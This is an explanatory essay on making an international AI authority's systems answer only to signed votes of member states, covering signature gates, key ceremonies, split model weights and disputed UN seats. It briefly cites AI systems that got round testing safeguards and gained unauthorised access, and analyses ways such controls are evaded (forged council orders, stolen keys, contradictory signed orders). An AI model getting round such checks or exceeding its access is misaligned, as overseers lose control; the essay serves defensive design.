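# Member states voting as the sole commander of an international authority's AI systems

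## What does it mean for an authority's AI systems to answer to its member states?

States set up international organisations by treaty to do together what they cannot do alone, or would not trust one another to do alone. People who want such a body for artificial intelligence often take as their model the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. One possible design would give an AI authority capable AI systems of its own that take orders only from a vote of the member states, and not from the director or staff. No such authority exists, so the case for and against the design rests on published proposals, voting theory, cryptography and the record of organisations that do their work through people.

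### The parts of an international organisation

Most international organisations have an assembly, a council and a secretariat. All members meet in the assembly, usually with long gaps between sessions. The council, often smaller, meets more frequently and makes the ongoing decisions. The secretariat is the permanent staff, led by a director, and does the daily work of drafting, hiring, inspecting and reporting. How much it decides for itself varies widely. *Member-dominated international organizations as actors* distinguishes organisations whose member states keep control of decisions from "bureaucratic" ones, where secretariats or courts decide, and most real cases mix the two. An authority whose AI systems obeyed only a vote of its member states would be member-dominated in its control of those systems, even if its director kept wide powers over the budget and the human staff.

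Political scientists describe these relations with the terms "principal" and "agent", borrowed from economics. The principal is the person or body whose instructions an agent, human or machine, should carry out. *Delegation under anarchy* (Hawkins, Lake and colleagues, 2006) defines delegation as a conditional grant of authority from principal to agent that is limited in time or scope and that the principal can revoke. Under this definition, the US Congress is not a president's principal merely because it can impeach and remove him. It becomes his principal when it authorises him to write, say, environmental rules on its behalf and can later withdraw that authority.

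Agency slack is action by an agent that its principal did not want and would have stopped if it could. It can take the form of shirking, where the agent puts in less effort than it should, or slippage, where the agent moves policy towards its own preferences. Hawkins and colleagues also distinguish discretion from autonomy. Discretion is freedom that the principal grants on purpose. For example, a commander grants discretion by ordering a lieutenant to take a hill and leaving the tactics open. Autonomy is whatever room for independent action remains once the principal has put its controls in place, whether or not it meant to leave any. Member states might well want inspection systems to have plenty of discretion over which servers to examine and in what order, but almost no autonomy.

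### One collective principal, or several separate ones

An international organisation answers to many states, and much depends on whether they instruct it jointly or separately. The standard distinction between collective and multiple principals comes from *Who delegates?* (Lyne, Nielson and Tierney, 2006), a chapter on development aid in the same volume as the essay by Hawkins and colleagues. A collective principal consists of several states that can instruct an agent only through one joint decision. For example, the owners of a block of flats might employ a caretaker through their residents' association. Any owner can complain to the caretaker, but only a resolution of the meeting counts as an instruction. With multiple principals, each one can instruct the agent separately, as when four lawyers share an assistant and two of them want different things done first.

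When flat owners instruct a caretaker through their meeting, they argue among themselves there, and the caretaker gets one instruction or none. An assistant shared by several lawyers who disagree has to choose between them, and may in time learn to play them off against each other. A collective principal such as the owners' meeting therefore gives clearer orders, but sometimes gives none.

A treaty can make member states a collective principal, and later practice can undo this. Graham (2015), in *Money and multilateralism*, showed how funding can have this effect. Members decide together how to spend fixed, mandatory contributions, but a donor who gives voluntarily and restricts the gift to a purpose decides how that money is spent. The United Nations has moved from relying mainly on mandatory contributions to relying disproportionately on restricted voluntary ones. Graham concludes that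 it has become more bilateral, in effect a set of separate deals between the organisation and its donors. This can happen without any change to the charter's voting rules. *IGOs as participants in an Authority Relationship* (2021) notes that the effective collective principal of an organisation with a global membership can also be a like-minded group of powerful governments.

### Four possible commanders

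A hypothetical authority has nine member states and a treaty that limits large training runs, the long computations that produce a new AI model. It has a director, a secretariat and a council with one seat for each member. Its AI systems read the records and monitoring equipment of big data centres in the member countries, compare the computing they find with what the operators have declared, and can halt a training run that breaks the limits. The largest member hosts more of these data centres than any other, and several small members host none. Late one Saturday, the systems find a large undeclared run on one member's territory, and somebody has to decide whether to halt it.

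The director could decide that night, with the technical staff at hand and personal responsibility for the result. Councils have often failed to act when action was urgent. Hawkins and colleagues include the complaint that states refused to give peacekeepers in Bosnia, Rwanda and Congo the authority and capacity to intervene. But whoever holds the director's office would then control the AI systems. MacAskill and Hadshar (2026), in *Thoughts on AGI and world government*, considered the same problem in a private company that builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. If the company makes the AI loyal to its chief executive, they think autocracy is likely. If the company makes it loyal to the firm's governance structure, they still see a major risk that the chief executive will outwit the board, collude with it or start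 ignoring it. The parallel is somewhat looser for a director, who normally serves a fixed term and owns none of the organisation, but not by much once the AI systems obey that one office.

The practical argument for letting the largest member command the systems is that the authority may not exist without that member. Hawkins and colleagues expect states to delegate less when voting rules fail to match the distribution of power. MacAskill and Hadshar worry that a push for fully global democratic control might lead the United States to go it alone. A single government also already has a working chain of command. But the other eight members would be opening their data centres to another state's AI systems and calling them international, which is close to what critics already allege when they call such organisations tools of the powerful. A rival of the largest member seems to have little reason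 to sign.

Letting each member command the systems separately instead has some appeal for inspections, because any member with a suspicion could send the systems to look and no majority could shield a friend from scrutiny. It works badly for halts, because members can give conflicting orders. On the Saturday in question, one member orders the systems to stop the run, the member that hosts the data centre orders them to let it continue, and a third orders a stop everywhere until Monday. The systems would need a rule for ranking these orders, and whoever wrote it would have decided the outcome in advance. If the latest order counts, the government quickest to issue new orders prevails, and if a halt always overrides a release, every member has a veto over every training run in nine countries.

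Command by vote removes that problem, since the systems receive one order or none. No single government can use them alone, and small members have more say than they otherwise would. But voting causes delay, the vote may fail, and a majority may use the systems against the other members. The result also has to reach the systems, and if an official announces it, that official is back in command. Signed orders that the systems could check for themselves are one way to avoid this.

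MacAskill and Hadshar roughly estimate the benefit of sharing control, using what they call a very simplified model. They suppose a 20% chance at any one time that the leader of a democratic country has authoritarian impulses. A project under one leader then runs a 20% risk that this leader will try to turn it into an autocracy. If four such leaders would have to act together, the chance drops to 0.16% (0.2⁴). In an authority of nine that votes by simple majority, any five members would be enough. On the same assumption, the chance that at least five of the nine leaders have such impulses at once is about 2%. If each member commands separately, one such leader is enough, and the chance of at least one among nine is about 87%.

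| Commander | What speaks for it | What speaks against it | Chance that enough commanders have authoritarian impulses, at 20% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| The director | Speed, technical knowledge, one person to hold responsible | Whoever holds or captures the office holds the machines | 20%, if the figure for national leaders carries over |
| The largest member | Its participation; an existing chain of command | Other members have little reason to trust or join | 20% |
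| Each member separately | No majority can block an inspection | Conflicting orders; one bad government is enough | 87% |
| The members by majority vote | One order at a time; no government can act alone | Delay, deadlock, capture by a majority | 2% |

If the leaders are independent, then at any risk below one half, not only 20%, a majority of nine is safer than one leader, and nine separate commanders are more dangerous than one. Independence is the weak assumption, because the same political mood can reach several countries in the same years. In a reply to MacAskill and Hadshar, a reader, Ebenezer Dukakis, argued that voters might also come to treat national elections as a way to control the global body, which would tie the members' politics together and leave a single point of failure. The calculation also describes one moment, though an authority might last for decades, and it leaves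 out other dangers, such as five well-meaning governments voting for something foolish. The 2% is therefore an argument for requiring several governments to agree, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an estimate of the risk.

### Why the choice matters more with AI than with staff

All of this would apply in some degree to an authority that employed only people. But such an authority depends on what its members lend it. States supply the troops for a peacekeeping mission, and inspectors need governments to give them access and political backing. A member that dislikes what the organisation is doing can therefore act outside the voting rules, by withholding what it lends or by pressuring people. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of the UN weapons inspectors in Iraq, who had wide discretion over which sites to visit and how to gather evidence but little autonomy, because the United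 States and other members of the Security Council constantly pressed them for particular results.

Capable AI systems would weaken this hold. If an authority's own systems can carry out inspections, analyse the findings and guard the servers they run on, it is hurt less when members refuse to send experts. Human staff also slow down a bad order, even when no rule requires it, because officials ask for instructions in writing, object, leak or resign. Systems that faithfully carry out every order from their commander would remove that check as well, and a few people, or even one, could then do what used to need the cooperation of hundreds. Informal pressure can also do harm, as the inspectors in Iraq found, and one may be glad to see less of it. But the less members can do outside the formal chain of command, the more it matters who is at the top of it.

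MacAskill and Hadshar imagine an intelligence explosion, in which AI speeds up AI research and so its own improvement, and argue that the project leading it could become a de facto world government. The project would gain more power over everyone else if progress were faster, lasted longer and relied less on outsiders. A company's own government could monitor it and intervene, but a consortium of governments would face fewer checks, particularly if it included the countries that make advanced chips. They call part of this speculative, hold their conclusions weakly, and published the note as work in progress.

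AI would reduce the nine-member authority's dependence on its members but not end it, because the authority would still need them for electricity, chips and sites, all of which lie on some state's territory. How much it would reduce that dependence is an open question, and the answer depends on what the systems can do and where their hardware is. But the definition of delegation requires that a principal be able to take its authority back, and here that becomes a practical test. If the nine states voted to switch the systems on and could no longer switch them off, they would have stopped being the principal, even if the treaty still called them that.

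For the authority's AI systems to answer to its member states, the director must be unable to command them, and the systems must also do what the vote ordered. Human officials shirk and drift from their mandates. Studies of this "agency slack", such as *When Do International Organizations Engage in Agency Slack?* (Heldt et al., 2022), start from cases in which member states thought that a bureaucracy had overstepped its mandate and tightened their oversight in response. AI systems may have the same problem. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) refers to capable systems that have recently got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems.

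### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments are still debating whether to create an international body for advanced AI, and they rarely discuss who would command its AI systems. Leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission signed the call just mentioned, which Finland's president Alexander Stubb and Norway's prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched on 21 September 2026. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) put the number at 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The signatories want AI to remain under "human direction, oversight and control" but do not specify which humans. They ask UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI systems cross certain capability thresholds. They do not list running AI systems among its functions. Støre compared the proposed body to the IAEA, according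 to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026), and the comparison suggests a body with human inspectors.

The call binds nobody and creates no agency, as Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) pointed out, and the United States, China, Britain, France and India did not sign it. At the UN Security Council in September, Michael Kratsios, science and technology adviser to the US president, rejected any centralised international control of AI. An opinion column, The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, discussed that refusal alongside two other American moves from the same weeks: a voluntary accord in which technology companies promised to monitor their models and admit outside auditors, and an agreement with Beijing on a channel for communicating about AI incidents, with a dialogue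 due in November. Washington is evidently willing to talk to a rival about accidents, but that falls far short of letting a council vote on American data centres.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres instead asked member states, at a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, to agree by next year on a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, The Brussels Times reported. In that account, he did not propose an authority with AI systems of its own.

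China has gone furthest in founding an organisation. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia and Kazakhstan, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Kazakhstan's president later signed the Finnish-Norwegian call too, so the two camps overlap a little. Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) gives the organisation's seat, its legal status as an independent intergovernmental body, and its aims of international cooperation and beneficial, safe and fair AI. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) adds Guterres's remark that "every nation needs a seat at the table". Neither account mentions organs, voting rules or AI systems that WAICO would run. The articles of the agreement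 may cover some of this, but nothing in the public reporting suggests that its members intended to command AI systems.

In *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026), Jianyun Huang, a lawyer at Sun Yat-sen University, sketches a more detailed design for WAICO. States would be equal in its plenary organs. A consortium for shared computing power and a facility for evaluating advanced models would each have a protocol with its own voting rules, and both would be accountable to a governing council. Military AI would fall outside the mandate. The design has nearly everything a commanded AI system would need, including the computers, but Huang does not discuss who would give such a system its orders.

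MacAskill and Hadshar come nearest to an answer. The most obvious approach, they write, is to give a project's governing board ultimate authority over its AI, including where the AI's written constitution is unclear or somebody wants to change it. They would give the countries on that board fixed, weighted votes under an interim arrangement, open to renegotiation after some years. The satellite consortium Intelsat began this way, and it is also the model for a separate "Intelsat for AGI" proposal. Each country would still need someone to represent it on the board. A former chief of staff at the OECD, writing in IPS Journal, asked who that would be in a new AI body. She thinks the Basel Committee, where banking supervisors from different countries agree common rules, works because its members hold roughly the same job at home. AI has no equivalent, because only a few countries have an AI ministry,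 and those ministries cannot investigate companies or punish them. In the nine-member authority, nine officials would cast the votes on that Saturday, and the treaty would have to specify who they are.

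## How could an AI system tell a valid vote from an official's order?

Suppose the treaty of the nine-member authority requires six votes for a halt, and on that Saturday six delegates vote for one. The AI systems still have to receive the result, and they cannot rely on the director's word for it. They need evidence that the members can produce together but the director cannot produce alone. Digital signatures, an old and common technique, can provide it. Web browsers check such signatures whenever they open a bank's website.

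### From the adopted text to the halt

A digital signature uses a pair of numbers, called keys. The signer keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The signer's device computes a third number, the signature, from the text and the private key. Anyone with the public key can check whether the signature fits both the key and the text. Because the signature depends on the whole text, changing "until Monday" to "until March" makes the check fail.

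One common method, RSA, works with remainders. In a toy version, the public key consists of the numbers 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. The device first condenses the order into a short number, its fingerprint; say this is 2. To sign, the device raises 2 to the seventh power, which gives 128, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 29. To check, the receiver raises 29 to the third power, which gives 24,389, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the fingerprint. A forger could work out the 7 in a minute by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real systems use numbers of 600 digits or more, which nobody knows how to factor on today's computers.

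On the Saturday, the council adopts a text that names the data centre, the training run and the length of the halt, along with a serial number, say 212, and an expiry time for the order. Each delegate who voted yes reads the text and signs it on a device that holds their state's private key. The signatures go to a gate, a small program or chip between the outside world and the AI systems that blocks any order without enough signatures. A clerk in the secretariat can collect and forward the signatures without gaining the power to make one. The clerk can still lose or delay them, so states would be wise to send copies to the gate themselves.

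The gate holds a list of the nine public keys. It checks each signature against the list, counts how many different members have signed, and refuses the order if there are fewer than six. It also checks the serial number and the lapse time, so that nobody can resend an old halt order with its six genuine signatures a year later. Once order 212 passes, the systems halt the run, and the gate records the text, the signatures and the time in a log. Each entry contains a fingerprint of the one before it, so a later change to one entry would show up in the next. If all nine capitals receive copies, the director cannot secretly keep a different version.

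The gate can verify only that six of the nine keys signed this exact text, not that the delegates understood it or signed it freely. It also depends on its list of keys, because anyone who can edit the list can replace the nine states' keys with their own.

### The arithmetic of six out of nine

Under a k-of-n rule, an order is valid once at least k of n key-holders have signed it. Here n is 9 and k is 6, with one key for each member. If some states had more votes than others, the threshold would apply to votes instead of key-holders. The gate counts only signatures, so abstaining or being unable to find the signing device has the same effect as voting no.

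If six of nine members must sign, an order can still pass when three refuse but fails when four do. The smallest blocking coalition is therefore four, or n−k+1 when k of n members must sign.

Suppose someone presents two contradictory orders numbered 212, one to halt the run and one to let it continue, each signed by six of the nine members. At least three members must have signed both, because two sets of k signatures from n members share at least 2k−n signers. The contradiction therefore cannot arise if no more than two members are willing to sign both. Three such members could produce it by persuading half of the remaining six that order 212 halts the run and the other half that it lets the run continue. Members who honestly change their minds can adopt order 213 instead of signing a second order 212.

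| Signatures required (k) out of 9 | Smallest blocking coalition | Lost keys the rule can absorb | Fewest members who must sign both of two contradictory orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| 7 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 8 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 9 |

In a body of nine, a simple majority of five lets one cheating member decide the vote if the other eight split evenly. Requiring unanimity removes that risk completely, but one lost key would then block every decision. A threshold of six or seven looks sensible, though this arithmetic doesn't account for how likely members are to agree.

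### Chips that accept only signed rules

The most detailed published scheme of this kind concerns AI chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) proposes adding a small security processor to each advanced chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip has computed and limit what it will compute. In one version, it enforces a set of rules, such as refusing to train models above a certain size unless they pass safety checks. It accepts a change to the rules only if all the participating states, or some large fraction of them, have signed it. The manufacturer builds the states' public keys into the processor during assembly. Neither a single government nor the international body that maintains the scheme could then rewrite the rules alone.

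Aarne and Petrie prefer a short list of "approvers", major states or blocs that must all sign, with smaller states perhaps sharing one key as a bloc. Unanimity makes abuse difficult, but they acknowledge that the rules can then be only as strict as the approver most relaxed about risk will accept, and that agreement takes longer as the list grows. Their alternative is a k-of-n vote. They expect major states to resist it unless each holds at least n−k votes, which they describe as enough to block a new rule alone. Blocking a rule actually takes n−k+1 votes. In a six-of-nine system, if a state with three votes refuses to sign, the other six can still pass the rule. The error does not damage their argument, but a treaty that copied it would leave some state without the veto it was meant to have.

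A worse problem comes from how the chips' rules are renewed. Each set of rules expires after a while, and if the approvers cannot agree on a successor, some fraction of them can sign an extension of the old set. Suppose all the approvers sign a stricter set, and one of them then secretly signs an extension of the old, looser set and installs it in some of its own data centres. Those chips have a valid extension and cannot detect that newer rules exist. If changes need k₁ signatures out of n and extensions need k₂, at least k₁+k₂−n members must sign both the new rules and the extension for both to be valid. With nine approvers, unanimous changes and single-signature extensions, one member signing both is enough. If changes need six of the nine and extensions need three, the formula gives zero, so three members who refused the new rules could extend the old ones without anyone signing both.

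Aarne and Petrie suggest three remedies, none of them complete. One is to require more signatures for an extension, but this also makes it easier for a group to extract concessions by refusing to sign. Another is for chips to report which rules they are running and block any return to an older set after installing a new one. But a state could claim that some of its chips had been lost in transit and put them in a secret data centre. The third is to lock each approver's private key inside a security processor of the same kind, which would number every signature it makes and prevent conflicting ones. They leave the details to further research.

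That last remedy would suit the nine-member authority rather well, because it has only nine signing devices to protect, compared with perhaps millions of chips. Publishing every signed order would also help, because if a member signed both for and against a halt under the same serial number, anyone who saw both signatures would have proof of cheating.

All of this assumes that nobody has tampered with the processor. Aarne and Petrie describe what it would take to convince rival states of this. Two blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the chip would lock itself if the processors' outputs differed. Inspectors could also take apart a random sample of finished devices. If a manufacturer slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production and inspectors examined one device in every thousand, they would have a 63% chance of catching at least one. A voting body should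 worry most about a state that finds a flaw in everyone's processors, exploits it, and then refuses to sign the update that would repair it.

In this scheme, a chip enforces a rule written as a program. Aarne and Petrie doubt that a program on the chip can always recognise a dangerous computation, since the harm often lies in what people do with the result. A capable AI system can instead take an order in ordinary language, such as "halt the undeclared run at this site", which can cover cases that no programmer foresaw. But the AI system has to interpret the order, and a signature doesn't verify that interpretation.

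### Splitting a secret, and splitting an AI model

Signatures let a group authorise an action. A related technique, secret sharing, splits a secret into shares so that the group can recover it only when enough members combine theirs. The usual method, devised by the cryptographer Adi Shamir, uses the fact that two points determine a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. Take the line y = 5 + 3x, which crosses the vertical axis at 5, and give each person one of the points (1, 8), (2, 11) and (3, 14). Any two of them can draw the line and read off the 5. One person has only a single point, and a line through it could cross the axis anywhere. Real systems do the arithmetic with remainders, so that one share reveals nothing about the secret. For a six-of-nine rule, the line is replaced by a curve that takes at least six points to determine.

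With signatures, the members never bring their private keys together, and every new order needs six new signatures. With secret sharing, six members pool their shares, which puts the whole secret in one place. Whoever controls that place can copy the secret and use it again without asking the members.

*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, applies this idea to an AI model itself. It proposes an "Intelsat for AGI" with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would encrypt the model's weights, the billions of numbers that training produces and that make up the finished system, and give each founder a part. Decrypting them would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. This is meant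 to stop the United States, which would host half of the computing, from seizing the data centres once AGI existed and carrying on alone. The United States would hold 52% of the votes and could decide most questions alone, but it could not decrypt the weights without five other governments.

Forethought attaches the condition "if technically feasible", and describes the specifics of the whole plan as almost certainly off-base. The hard part is the time after decryption. A model has to be in a readable form somewhere in order to run, and during that time the weights are in the memory of machines on some state's territory. Strong hardware could keep them inside sealed processors, but then the protection comes from the hardware. Split weights would therefore do most to prevent two things: someone walking off with a stored copy, and someone restarting a system that the members had shut down and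 locked. They would do nothing to show a running system whether tonight's order came from the council. (For the first danger the plan has another safeguard as well, kill switches in the data centres for every founder.)

### The ceremony for the internet's root key

Groups already control an important key in this way. The domain name system (DNS) translates names such as example.org into the numbers that computers use to find each other. Forged answers could send people to a false site, so a security extension, DNSSEC, adds digital signatures, and one key sits at the top of the chain. IANA, which keeps the internet's central registries, is part of the non-profit corporation ICANN. Under IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025), the top key stays inside tamper-resistant devices, and activating a device takes three of seven officers. The officers must come from outside ICANN,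 its affiliate that operates the key, and Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. A second key, which protects the backups, is split among outside volunteers by secret sharing, and recovering it takes five of seven shares.

The officers meet for what engineers call a key ceremony. IANA's *Key Signing Ceremonies* lists about four a year, most of which produce the signatures for the next three months. According to IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles*, one staff member follows a script to carry out nearly every step, another records any departure from it, and two more open the safes. The outside officers provide their smart cards and watch the proceedings alongside an external auditor. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), which one of the volunteers wrote, adds that the devices holding the key never connect to a network and can destroy it if they detect tampering. IANA's public policy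 gives the PIN for every officer's card, 11223344, so the security depends on who has the cards and who is watching, and hardly at all on a secret number.

So officials do nearly all the work on the root key and still cannot use it alone, which is close to what the nine-member authority would need from its secretariat. But three of seven is a looser rule than six of nine. By the formula above, 2k−n is −1, so two groups of officers with nobody in common could each activate the key. This is tolerable because the safes, the script and the audience prevent a rival ceremony, and because there is little disagreement about what to sign. The officers are also private experts, with no government's interests to defend. The ceremonies are therefore good evidence that the mechanics work for years, but weak evidence of what would happen among states quarrelling over a live order.

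The pandemic tested the arrangement in March 2020, when the officers could not travel. IANA staff asked the technical community about alternatives, including having officers send in their access keys and drilling open the deposit boxes that held their cards. Myasoedov (2020) replied on the mailing list that using the credentials without their owners present would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes the compromise its board then approved. Officers sent their credentials to different staff members and took part by video, seven people attended in person, and the event was livestreamed to the public. Staff made nine months of signatures at once to avoid repeating this during 2020. Four officers had handed over keys, according to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony* (2020).

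By every account this was open and sensible, and the officers agreed to it. But for one day the organisation's staff held enough cards to use the key, and the devices worked as usual because they can check a card but not who is holding it. An AI authority would face the same temptation in an emergency, when someone will propose that delegates who cannot reach their devices send their keys to headquarters. For the gate to work, the treaty has to forbid this, and the members have to keep spare signing devices in several places instead.

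Keys also have to be replaced, and an authority could copy the internet's procedure for doing so. On 11 October 2026 the root key changed for the second time. DNS servers accept a new root key if the old one has signed it and they have then seen it continuously for 30 days. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) points out that a forger would therefore have to control the infrastructure for more than a month before the servers trusted a false key. The new key had been public since January 2025, and by July 2026 more than 95% of the servers that report such data had adopted it, according to ICANN. The change went ahead as planned, although ICANN was looking into reports that it had affected some systems, according to JPRS's *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026). The next replacement will be harder because it will probably introduce a new signing method that can withstand quantum computers.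 Gates that run for decades will need a way to change their signing method as well as their keys.

### A gate, or a model that has learned to obey votes

A different approach would leave out the gate and train the AI system to follow only the council's decisions. AI developers already train their models to follow documents that describe how the models should behave and whose instructions should prevail, such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. Under Forethought's draft treaty, the members would set limits on such a document by a two-thirds majority, including that the AI must not be loyal to any single country or person.

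Training has advantages that a gate lacks. A trained system could notice that an order with six valid signatures makes no sense, perhaps because it names a hospital, and ask the council to confirm it. It could also refuse a small unauthorised instruction from an engineer halfway through a task, long after the gate's check. Most of an inspection consists of small steps that no council would vote on one by one.

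But a trained disposition is not fully reliable. Suppose a model wrongly accepts an official's fake "decision of the council" once in a thousand attempts. An official who makes a thousand varied attempts then has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and an official inside the building may be able to make them in an afternoon. Even a billion attempts would not noticeably improve the chance of forging an RSA signature. A model that sees only text also can't reliably tell whether a message claiming that six states have voted is true unless it checks signatures, in which case the check provides the protection. Anyone who can retrain the model can also change whom it obeys, so retraining would have to require an order from the council.

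The gate controls which orders reach the AI system, but it cannot stop the system from acting without orders. A signature check would not have prevented the unauthorised access that the Finnish-Norwegian call cites. The gate also fails if it is only a program on a server that the director's technicians administer, since they can edit the program.

Both weaknesses are reasons to put the check where the action takes effect. If the switch that halts a training run sits in the data centre and requires six signatures, neither a disobedient AI system nor a disobedient director can operate it without them. Aarne and Petrie's chips use the same principle. It works for actions that pass through a few physical points, such as halting a run or opening a locked set of records. The rest of the work, reading files and judging what is suspicious, has no switch to guard, so the members would have to rely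 on training and supervision. A sensible authority would use this kind of check for the few acts that could do serious harm and accept the weaker guarantee for everything else.

### Stolen keys and coerced delegates

A thief needs six keys to command the systems alone, but fewer are still useful. With two stolen keys, a thief who wants a halt needs only four genuine signatures. A stolen key can be used to sign anything, so three are enough to make contradictory orders possible. A lost key has the same effect as a permanent refusal to sign, and losing a fourth would freeze the authority altogether. Some precautions in IANA's policy would carry over directly. Every holder of a share must prove once a year that they still have it, and if anyone loses track of a backup device in transit, the operator must treat the keys on it as compromised.

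If a state's stolen key has to approve its replacement, as on the internet, the thief can approve a key of their own. The state therefore needs another way to replace the key, such as a reserve key in a vault at home or a vote of the other members. A vote is simpler, but members who can replace another state's key can install one that they control, and so supply a missing signature wherever the treaty requires more than six. A waiting period of some weeks, with the disputed key suspended, would give the state time to object.

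Coercion is harder to deal with, because a signature made at gunpoint is still mathematically valid. A partial solution is to split each state's key itself, so that the state's signature requires, say, two of three officials in different cities. This makes it harder to get a state's signature through threats or bribery, though it slows every vote a little. Pressure from a delegate's own government is different, because a government is entitled to instruct its delegate, and an authority that answers to states has to allow it. Such instructions become a problem when it is unclear who the government is.

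### One seat and two governments

In February 2021 Myanmar's military overthrew the elected government of Aung San Suu Kyi. On 26 February Kyaw Moe Tun, her government's ambassador to the United Nations, appealed to the General Assembly for action against the coup. The new rulers dismissed him the next day, but he still held the seat more than five years later. In September 2026 the military-backed government accused him of illegal activities and said it was seeking legal action against him through Interpol and American agencies, The Straits Times reported in *Myanmar government revokes status and seeks action against UN envoy*.

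Each year a committee of nine states examines the credentials of delegates to the General Assembly. The Taliban, who took power in Afghanistan in 2021, want to replace the ambassador they inherited. That December the Assembly deferred a decision on the seats of Afghanistan and Myanmar, which left the existing ambassadors in place, according to UN News' *General Assembly defers decision on Afghanistan and Myanmar seats*. It did the same in 2022, when it also put off rival claims to Libya's seat, according to Cyprus Mail's *U.N. shelves bid by Afghan Taliban, Myanmar junta for representation* (2022). For the 2024 session the committee had two sets of Afghan credentials, one from the mission in New York and one from the foreign ministry in Kabul, and postponed the matter without a vote, according to a United Nations report. In December 2025 the Assembly again left Kyaw Moe Tun in place as Myanmar's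 ambassador, with two competing sets of credentials on file, according to BNI's *UN General Assembly keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun as Myanmar’s UN representative*. Burma Campaign UK welcomed the same outcome a year later in *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026).

UN bodies resolve the doubt in different ways. The General Assembly's practice is to keep the existing delegate. But when two delegations claimed to represent Myanmar at a UN trade and development conference in October 2025, the credentials committee took no action on either, which left Myanmar without an accredited delegation (UNCTAD, 2025).

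Suppose a gate accepts orders signed by six of the authority's nine members, and one member suffers a coup. If the authority follows the General Assembly, the ousted government's delegate keeps a working key, perhaps for years, from an office abroad. The new rulers control the country's data centres but have no vote over the systems that inspect them. If the authority follows the trade conference and suspends the key, an order still needs six signatures, so three refusals can block it instead of four. With three seats in dispute, all six remaining members would have to sign every order. Lowering the threshold to match would fix this, but whoever decides which governments count could then make their own orders easier to pass. Letting both claimants sign for the same seat would be worst, because one member could then sign two contradictory orders without anyone breaking the rules.

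Somebody has to choose who represents Myanmar, because the gate has only a list of keys. Who governs the country is a political question on which the committee's own members disagree. China and Russia support the military-backed government and the United States has sanctioned dozens of its leaders, according to Arab News' *Myanmar says UN envoy illegitimate ahead of credentials decision*, and all three sit on the committee. Postponing the decision matters less for one of 193 seats in an assembly than for a seat that carries one of the six signatures that can halt a training run, because each year of delay then leaves a share of command with whoever held the key on the day of the coup.

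## What power stays outside the vote?

Suppose that nobody disputes any of the nine seats, no state has lost its key, and the gate accepts only orders with six genuine signatures. Then no director, technician or single government can order a halt. The secretariat still has power, because the vote comes late in a longer process. Before the vote, somebody finds out what happened, drafts the options and decides which of them the council should consider first. After it, somebody works out what the adopted text requires. In most organisations the staff do this work, and in this authority they would share it with the AI systems.

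### How far members control their organisations

Existing organisations provide evidence of how much control members keep, but only over human staff. The World Bank lends to poorer countries, and its member governments vote according to their shares. In the 1980s it financed a highway through the Amazon rainforest in the Brazilian state of Rondônia, and settlers followed the road and cleared large areas of forest. In *Delegation to International Organizations*, Nielson and Tierney (2003) asked how member states could rein in such an organisation. They listed four ways, which were choosing the staff, monitoring them, adding procedural checks and changing the contract. They then examined the Bank's reforms and its lending from 1980 to 2000.

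A study reported in BYU News' *Study finds World Bank 'greener,' despite critics' claims* sorted every World Bank loan from the period it covered into five categories. Traditional loans, mostly for big infrastructure, made up almost half of the portfolio in 1980. By 1998, social and environmental projects had become the most common types. Lending improved significantly after 1985 and after 1992, years in which leaders of the US Congress threatened to withdraw funding.

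So members can change what a large bureaucracy does, though Nielson compared it to turning an ocean liner. The pressure that preceded the change, however, came from the largest shareholder's legislature, not from a vote of the Bank's board. Such pressure would have less effect on an AI authority that needed less of its members' money and staff. A loan's category is also weak evidence of its effects on the ground. Tamar Gutner, another political scientist, criticised the study's methods and data, and Nielson and Tierney (2005) replied in *Theory, Data, and Hypothesis Testing*. In *Explaining the Gaps between Mandate and Performance*, Gutner (2005) considered the Bank's environmental record uneven despite numerous reforms, and traced part of the problem to the states themselves, which give the Bank complex tasks that are hard to reconcile.

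Iraq is closer to the nine-member authority, because the inspectors there took their orders from a vote. After the Gulf War of 1991, the UN Security Council set up a commission, UNSCOM, to verify that Iraq had destroyed its chemical and biological weapons and its longer-range missiles. The IAEA did the same for nuclear weapons. To give the inspectors a new instruction, the Council needed nine votes out of fifteen and no veto from any of its five permanent members. Tierney (2008), in *Delegation Success and Policy Failure*, compared the inspectors' formal mandates with what they did between 1991 and 2003 when single members pressured them. In 1998 Russia and France complained that the inspectors were too aggressive, and UNSCOM refused to change its methods without an instruction from the whole Council. In 2002 and early 2003 the United States was preparing for war and wanted UNSCOM's successor,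 UNMOVIC, to report a serious breach, but it could do very little to shape the reports.

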